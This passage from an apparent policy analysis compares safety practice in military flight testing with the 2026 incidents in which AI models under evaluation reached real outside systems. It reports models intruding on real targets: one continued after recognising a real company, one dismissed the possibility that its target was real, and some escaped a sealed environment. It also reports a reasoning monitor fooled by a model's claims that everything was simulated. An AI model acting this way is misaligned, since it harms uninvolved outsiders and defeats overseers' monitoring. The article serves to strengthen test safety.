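| Hazard analysis | Treat contact with real systems as a hazard and check every connection before the test | Very probably |
| Outside safety review | Make Anthropic and Irregular state in writing whether the internet is available, and prove it | Probably |
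| Limits widened in steps | Begin with short, closely supervised runs | Probably not |
| Criteria for stopping | Stop at the first contact with an outside address | Yes, if software had applied the rule automatically |
| Independent means to end the test | Cut the network connection from outside the model's environment | Yes, if something had triggered it in time |
| Mishap investigation | Investigate the January incident and warn everyone using Irregular's tests | Probably, but nobody had noticed that incident |

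The check before the test would have been the most reliable step, because it could have found the open connection regardless of how the model behaved. Anthropic's first review found intrusions in only six of 141,006 runs. At that rate, 1,000 supervised runs would have had about a 4% chance of including an intrusion, if runs were independent. Gradually widening the limits is therefore a poor way to discover such rare attacks on outsiders. It could still have limited the damage, since each run with an intrusion involved at least 10 hours of active work.

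A safety review would also have addressed the misunderstanding. Sabin cites a source who said Irregular and the AI companies had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards. A board that had to approve a written plan would almost certainly have asked whether the machines were online. Richard and colleagues see the July disclosures as a sign that testing is still largely improvised and lacks engineering standards.

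A stopping rule based on network traffic does not depend on what the model believes about its target. A rule that the model stops when it realises its target is real is less reliable. Google's model did stop at that point, but Mythos 5 considered the possibility and dismissed it, and Claude Opus 4.7, in another of the incidents, recognised that it had reached a real company and continued anyway.

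The monitor that triggers the stop should also not depend entirely on the model it watches. Anthropic tested several monitors on records of the incidents. One kind, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's arguments that everything was simulated. A flight termination system would have the same flaw if it relied on the missile's own computer to detect that the missile was off course. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but any monitor that reads a model's reasoning needs a backup that does not.

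The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in a test that Irregular had also built. If somebody had noticed it, traced the cause through a mishap investigation and warned Irregular's other customers, they could probably have prevented Google's incidents in May and Anthropic's later ones. Airlines and air forces share accident findings to prevent such repeats. AI companies have now shared theirs voluntarily, but Anthropic began its review only after a competitor disclosed a different kind of failure.

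Anthropic has since given METR wide access to records and staff for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the models' behaviour in OpenAI's incident. These inquiries are more independent than a company's own, but each company negotiated the terms of access, whereas an Air Force unit that loses an aircraft does not choose its investigators.

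OpenAI's incident would have been harder to catch. The company's staff had tested the sealed environment, and a connection check would probably have found nothing, because the models got out through an unknown flaw. To catch it, a hazard analysis would have had to assume that the first barrier might fail, and so require a second. The stopping rules might have helped most. An agent had obtained forbidden internet access in May, and a rule to stop all such tests until someone understood how it had done so would have applied weeks before the models reached Hugging Face.

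### Whether tests without a crew need lighter rules

Safety procedures take time, and some exist mainly to protect the pilot. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), therefore recommends that the Pentagon "broaden" its test safety policies to suit AI and autonomous systems and make testing more efficient. CNAS acknowledges that a failure could still be expensive or disrupt operations, but points out that the risk to human lives differs from that of a crewed aircraft. It does not say that the Pentagon should relax its rules, though greater efficiency would presumably mean lighter rules for some uncrewed tests.

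A shorter safety review makes sense for a small drone over an empty desert, because there is no pilot to protect and a crash would lose the team only the drone. The case for a shorter review is weaker for a large drone near a town, where a crash could hurt people on the ground. With no pilot on board to take control, testers also need another way to end the flight.

Experience with the X-62A suggests that strong protection can speed up testing. Its engineers could change flight-critical software between flights partly because a safety pilot was ready to take over. Without one, they would have needed much more evidence that each new version was safe before flying it.

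The CNAS argument does not apply well to software connected to the internet. Nobody is on board, but the people at risk are outsiders who have not agreed to a test and may not know that one is happening. A range can keep people out of the area a drone has enough fuel to reach, but a model that gets online can reach systems in any country within seconds. None of the companies reported any injuries in 2026, but a model that disrupted a hospital's network could easily cause some.

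Developers also can't rely on their products' safeguards during testing, because evaluators turn them off to measure a model's full abilities. Anthropic says that its product safeguards would have blocked what its models did, and OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal setup and instructions could make attacks on infrastructure over 100 times less likely. Without these safeguards, the test environment has to do more to restrain the model.

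Many AI tests could still have very light rules. For example, a model that answers biology questions without tools cannot break into anything. A sensible policy would sort tests by what the model could reach if the main barrier failed and by how good the model is at getting through barriers. Most tests would then need only an automatic check, and a safety board could concentrate on the few that combine a model skilled at hacking, weak safeguards and a possible route to the internet. Checking a connection also takes far less time than the companies lost by pausing their tests after the incidents.

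Some tests may need the real internet, since a sealed imitation is less realistic and a model may recognise it as a test. Anthropic says it will work with outside evaluators in such cases to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes beyond its permitted targets. They could test this by sending a harmless request to a decoy set up outside those targets and measuring how quickly the connection is cut.
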